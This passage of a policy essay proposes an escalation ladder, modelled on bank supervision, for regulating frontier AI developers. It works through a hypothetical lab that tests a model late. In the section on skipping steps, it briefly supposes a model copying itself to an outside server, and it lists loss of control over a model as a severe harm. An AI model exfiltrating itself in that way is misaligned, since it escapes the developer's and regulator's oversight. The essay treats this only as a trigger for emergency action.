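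Regulating the company also covers weaknesses that belong to no particular model, such as poor vetting of staff. It avoids relying on training compute, which can be a poor guide to a model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's small o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a 2024 California bill. They leave open what duties companies should have, which could range from disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants, and they do not propose enforcement steps.

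They also warn that a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A badly designed ladder could have the same effect. The ladder should penalize a developer for failing to test or for hiding a result, but never for promptly reporting a bad one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved toward supporting stronger regulation over the past six months. In June 2026, he called for rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. On November 30, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that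 improves its successors, and pacing the frontier.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main details of Amodei's proposal. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to "a well-defined administrative process". For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

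The five principles provide for inspection and prohibition but include nothing like a bank supervisor's written finding. An official who discovered that a company had tested a model three weeks late would need a measure stronger than a complaint but milder than a ban.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and start-ups can't. He argued that the costs would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In October, he had criticized a draft safety bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for a compute threshold that he said would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. But he allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (post reproduced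 in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

A spending threshold of $1 billion would answer most of this objection, since a start-up that adapts small models for businesses would spend far less. The threshold would not stop the largest developers from shaping the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Such conflicts of interest are a good reason to keep companies from writing or enforcing the rules, but they do little to justify having no rules.

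Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability alone would do little about late testing, because a developer that tests late may harm nobody, in which case nobody can sue, or may cause more damage than it can pay for.

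OpenAI has its own plan, which includes a stronger federal center for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized the plan as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An escalation ladder also has prerequisites. The regulator needs written duties to enforce, a right to inspect and people who understand what they are inspecting before its first finding can mean anything. The US federal government has none of these for frontier AI, and VandeHei and Allen reported on December 2 that Amodei's September appeal had led to no new laws.

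### Bank deadlines are too slow

Findings at US banks have generally taken 12 to 18 months to close, but AI developers replace their models much faster. The blogger Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, recalled writing about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in early summer and was using Fable 5.1 by September 12. These are dates of use, not release, but they indicate that the successor arrived within about three months. At one model every three months, a finding that took 12 to 18 months to close would stay open through four to six models.

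Although some of those models would be minor updates, a company that tests too late repeats the mistake with each important one, and it may use a model internally well before selling it. A deadline for an AI developer should therefore depend on events as well as dates. The developer should correct the weakness before it next trains, uses or releases a model that the weakness could affect.

Some repairs will still take many months, whatever deadline the regulator sets. A developer may need a year, for example, to rebuild the systems that protect its models from theft. The regulator can limit what the developer does in the meantime.

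### A ladder with seven steps

The ladder below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a law that creates an agency run by three commissioners and gives its examiners roughly the same access as a developer's employees. The law covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and gives them a few duties, such as finishing dangerous-capability tests before anyone outside the testing team uses a model. "Severe harm" means mass casualties, comparable damage, or the loss of control over a model.

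| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A practice could be better but breaks no duty | Lead examiner | None |
| Finding | The developer breaks a duty or a promise in its safety framework, or has a weakness that could reasonably lead to severe harm | Lead examiner, after specialists have had five working days to comment | 30 days, or before the next model that the weakness affects, if sooner |
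| Urgent finding with interim limits | Severe harm could come before the correction, or the developer misses a finding's deadline | Head of supervision, within two days | Limits apply at once; correction within 14 days |
| Written undertaking | The correction needs more than 14 days and the developer accepts a timetable | Head of supervision and the developer's board | Dated stages, with a charge for each late day |
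| Published order | The developer refuses an undertaking, misses a stage or misleads examiners | The commissioners, within 10 days | A date in the order; any daily charge continues |
| Restriction on training or deployment | The developer misses the order's deadline | Automatic, unless the commissioners publish their reasons for waiting | Starts the next day, with a review every 30 days |
| Withdrawal | A model in use poses a risk of severe harm that no restriction can contain | The commissioners, or one of them alone for up to seven days in an emergency | Hours or days, depending on the danger |

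Each step also needs a test for ending it, a rule on publicity and a way to appeal.

| Step | When it ends | What the public sees | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | At once; examiners do not track it | Nothing | None |
| Finding | The correction works in a test and again on the next model | The number, subjects and ages of open findings, every quarter | An independent panel, within 10 days; the deadline keeps running |
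| Urgent finding with interim limits | Limits end when the immediate danger has passed; the finding stays open until the correction works | The same, and a notice when the limits end | The panel rules within five days; the limits stay in force |
| Written undertaking | Every stage is complete and works | A summary when the board signs | None, because the board can refuse to sign |
| Published order | Examiners and an outside evaluator confirm the correction | The full text, except details that would help an attacker | A federal court; the order stays in force unless the court suspends it |
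| Restriction on training or deployment | The developer complies with the order | The terms and the starting date | A federal court, within 14 days |
| Withdrawal | A new assessment shows that the developer can use or sell the model safely | The reasons, once they are safe to publish | A federal court, within 14 days of the withdrawal |

The powers to delay, change or stop a deployment come from Wills's proposal, and the spending threshold is Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. Employee-like access, checks before internal use and the power to block training come from Amodei's plan. Bank supervision is the source of the distinction between observations and findings, the rule that officials must escalate or explain why not, and the daily charge announced in advance. The deadlines, the division of decisions among officials, the publicity rules and the appeal periods are invented for this ladder.

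In this ladder, a developer that ignores a finding moves up a step for that reason alone, whereas a US bank that ignores a matter requiring attention does not. Developers are instead protected from examiners who turn personal opinions into requirements by an early appeal to an independent panel. This is quicker and suits a weakness that may matter again within weeks.

The publicity rules are also more open than those for banks, because an AI developer has no depositors who could start a run. Its customers may leave, but they are unlikely to ruin it in two days. There is a stronger case for keeping descriptions of security holes secret, since they would help thieves, and the agency can withhold those details while still disclosing that a finding exists. With so few developers, readers will often guess which one a statistic describes, but that seems acceptable.

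The restriction step needs the most care, because a measure can look severe and achieve little. Lifland estimates that delaying one pre-training run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, as Anthropic recently did, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If developers consistently waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These are median estimates from an uncertain model, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. If they are roughly right, a regulator should restrict how a developer uses its models and computers for research before it delays individual training runs.

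Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap is meant to slow the whole field, but a regulator could also impose one on a single developer that had ignored an order. This would be the closest counterpart to Wells Fargo's asset limit. Customers would keep the models they already use, but the developer would steadily fall behind its rivals.

### One finding on the ladder

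Kestrow, a hypothetical AI developer, has rules that require it to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before its researchers use the model. On March 1, 2028, it gives a new model to 800 researchers. The testing team finishes on March 22 and finds nothing alarming. On April 3, an examiner compares the access logs with the test records and notices that researchers had access to the model for three weeks before testing was finished.

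The examiners issue a finding on April 10 but impose no interim limits, because the model has now passed its tests. Kestrow's computer system still lets a manager open access to a model without asking the testing team, so the next model could be in use before anyone has checked whether it can help with a weapon or work around Kestrow's security. The head of research is responsible for installing a block on such access, which must be in place by May 10 or before the next model goes into internal use, whichever comes first.

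Most findings should end at this step. Kestrow would install the block, and the examiners would check it by trying to open access to a dummy model with no test record. They would close the finding if the system blocked that attempt and then blocked access to the next real model until its tests were complete, but a revised policy document would not be enough.

Suppose instead that Kestrow starts using its next model on May 2 with the tests half done and no block in place. It has missed the deadline, even though May 10 has not arrived. On May 4, the head of supervision issues an urgent finding that only the testing team may use the model and that nobody may use it to write code for Kestrow's training systems. The tests end on May 12, again with harmless results, and the limits end the same day.

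The correction is due on May 18, but Kestrow explains that the block requires a new access system, which will take until the end of June. On May 18, its board signs an undertaking. Until the block works, two named managers must confirm in writing that the tests are complete before anyone else uses a new model. Kestrow will owe $250,000 for each day after June 30 that the block isn't working. If it saves $2 million a month, or about $67,000 a day, by keeping its engineers on other work, the charge is nearly four times the saving.

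Kestrow misses the deadline because its engineers are busy with a launch, although a firm that only compared costs would finish on time. The commissioners publish an order on July 10 with a deadline of July 31, which Kestrow also misses. On August 1, it loses the right to bring any new model into internal use, but its customers notice no change.

Kestrow finishes the block on August 20 and owes $12.75 million for 51 late days. The examiners and an outside evaluator test the block on August 24, and the restriction ends. But the finding stays open until the next model has gone through properly.

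The public learned of the problem from the undertaking 38 days after the finding, and the restriction came 113 days after the finding. Depositors at Larkfield, the invented bank, waited more than 20 months to learn of the problem there.

The case is easy in one important respect, because records show whether Kestrow finished its tests before March 1. If the examiners had instead thought the tests were too weak, Kestrow's scientists could have disagreed in good faith, and the independent panel would have had to choose between them.

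### Where the banking comparison is weak

Bank supervisors can fall back on capital, a number that they and the banks both accept even though it can mislead. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that draws mainly on bank supervision, notes that finance and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk, but that there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model. The essay argues that the lack of an agreed measure favors flexible supervision over fixed rules.

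That argument is only partly convincing. Flexible supervisors can learn as the science improves, but without a common measure they can also be more arbitrary, and developers can more easily dispute every finding. This is less of a problem on the lower steps, where examiners can check whether a company ran a test, protected a model or kept a promise. The upper steps may require someone to decide how dangerous a model is. Lifland thinks such contested judgments are unavoidable for now and would still give the government the power to make them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. A ladder can make developers carry out the safety work that experts already know how to specify, but it can't establish whether that work is sufficient.

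A deeper problem is that the harm may be sudden and permanent. The enforcement pyramid suits a long relationship, in which a regulator can punish a firm that cheats once the next time. After a bank fails, deposit insurance and a receiver limit the damage. But a regulator cannot recover a stolen model that thieves have copied, or undo an epidemic, so waiting for the first violation may be too late. For the worst dangers, the law therefore needs to set conditions that developers must meet in advance, such as Amodei's risk assessments before training and internal use. Regulators can then use the ladder to enforce those conditions, and interim limits to contain the danger while a dispute continues.

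The number of examiners needed is less of an obstacle than it first appears. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups. The paper counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier, so supervising them with teams of the same size would take 45 to 120 people. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such companies, which would raise the maximum to 200.

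Finding 200 people who can judge a frontier developer's work will be much harder than paying them. Wills hopes public service and decision-making power will attract some who could earn more in industry. Fees from the developers could finance better salaries, as fees commonly do in bank supervision. But the FDIC struggled for years to fill examiner posts for large banks in New York, even though AI companies were not competing to hire those examiners. A new agency would probably have to start with a few developer duties it could check well.

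Scarcity also makes officials more likely to come to favor the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. Examiners may hope for a job at the developer or absorb its way of thinking. Wills's remedies, listed in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, include rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and conducting reviews that compare several companies on one subject. Five years is too long in this industry. If a developer produced a model every three months, an examiner would see 20 models before moving on. Rotation every two years would be safer, though each new examiner would need time to learn how the company works.

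Braithwaite argues that regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power" unless third parties take part. The illustrated ladder gives outsiders a limited role, through the quarterly figures and the evaluator who helps decide when an order can end. A legislature could go further by letting independent evaluators see every finding and demand a written answer when an old finding has not been escalated.

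Findings can also become a box-ticking exercise in which developers produce tidy documents and examiners count them rather than assess them. About half of the findings open at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed were unrelated to the risks that caused its failure. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that companies can most easily game reports whose form they can predict, and recommends that supervisors remain free to ask for anything relevant and sometimes repeat a surprising safety test themselves. Unannounced attempts to break a rule, like the dummy model at Kestrow, serve the same purpose. They take more skill than reading a policy, so supervisors would need to solve the staffing problem first.

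Developers might respond to an escalation ladder by moving abroad. A related fear is that safety rules would let China catch up. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that the lead is long enough for the slowdown that safety requires, which could last many years, and thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

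The ladder requires much less than a long slowdown. Kestrow's tests took three weeks, and moving its staff and data centers to another country would have taken far longer. A government can also apply its rules to any company that sells models in its market, as the EU does. But that gives it little control over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory abroad, and Kestrow's weakness concerned internal use. Countries with large AI industries would need to agree on at least the duties that apply before internal use.

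### When to skip steps

A regulator should skip steps when severe harm could happen before the next step takes effect, especially if the harm would be irreversible. If Kestrow's late tests had shown, while 800 people were using the model, that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the agency should have restricted access that day and written the finding afterward. If the logs had shown the model copying itself to an outside server, a single commissioner should have ordered Kestrow to shut down every copy it controlled.

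Dishonesty is another reason to skip the lower steps, because they depend on what the developer tells its examiners. If Kestrow's managers had altered the test dates, a private finding would have done very little, and the agency should have gone directly to a published order and checked the other records those managers had supplied.

The agency should also skip the daily charge when it would not change a developer's behavior. A developer that believes it must reach some goal before its rivals, whatever the cost, will pay and carry on. Restrictions can still stop it because they work even if the developer does not care about saving money.

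The agency should move faster to contain a danger than to punish the developer. If a company reports an alarming test result on the day it finds it, the agency may have to limit the model at once, but it should impose no charge and issue no finding unless the developer also broke a duty. Otherwise, other companies will hesitate to run such tests. An emergency decision by one commissioner should expire after seven days unless the others confirm it, because a frightened official can misjudge a model.
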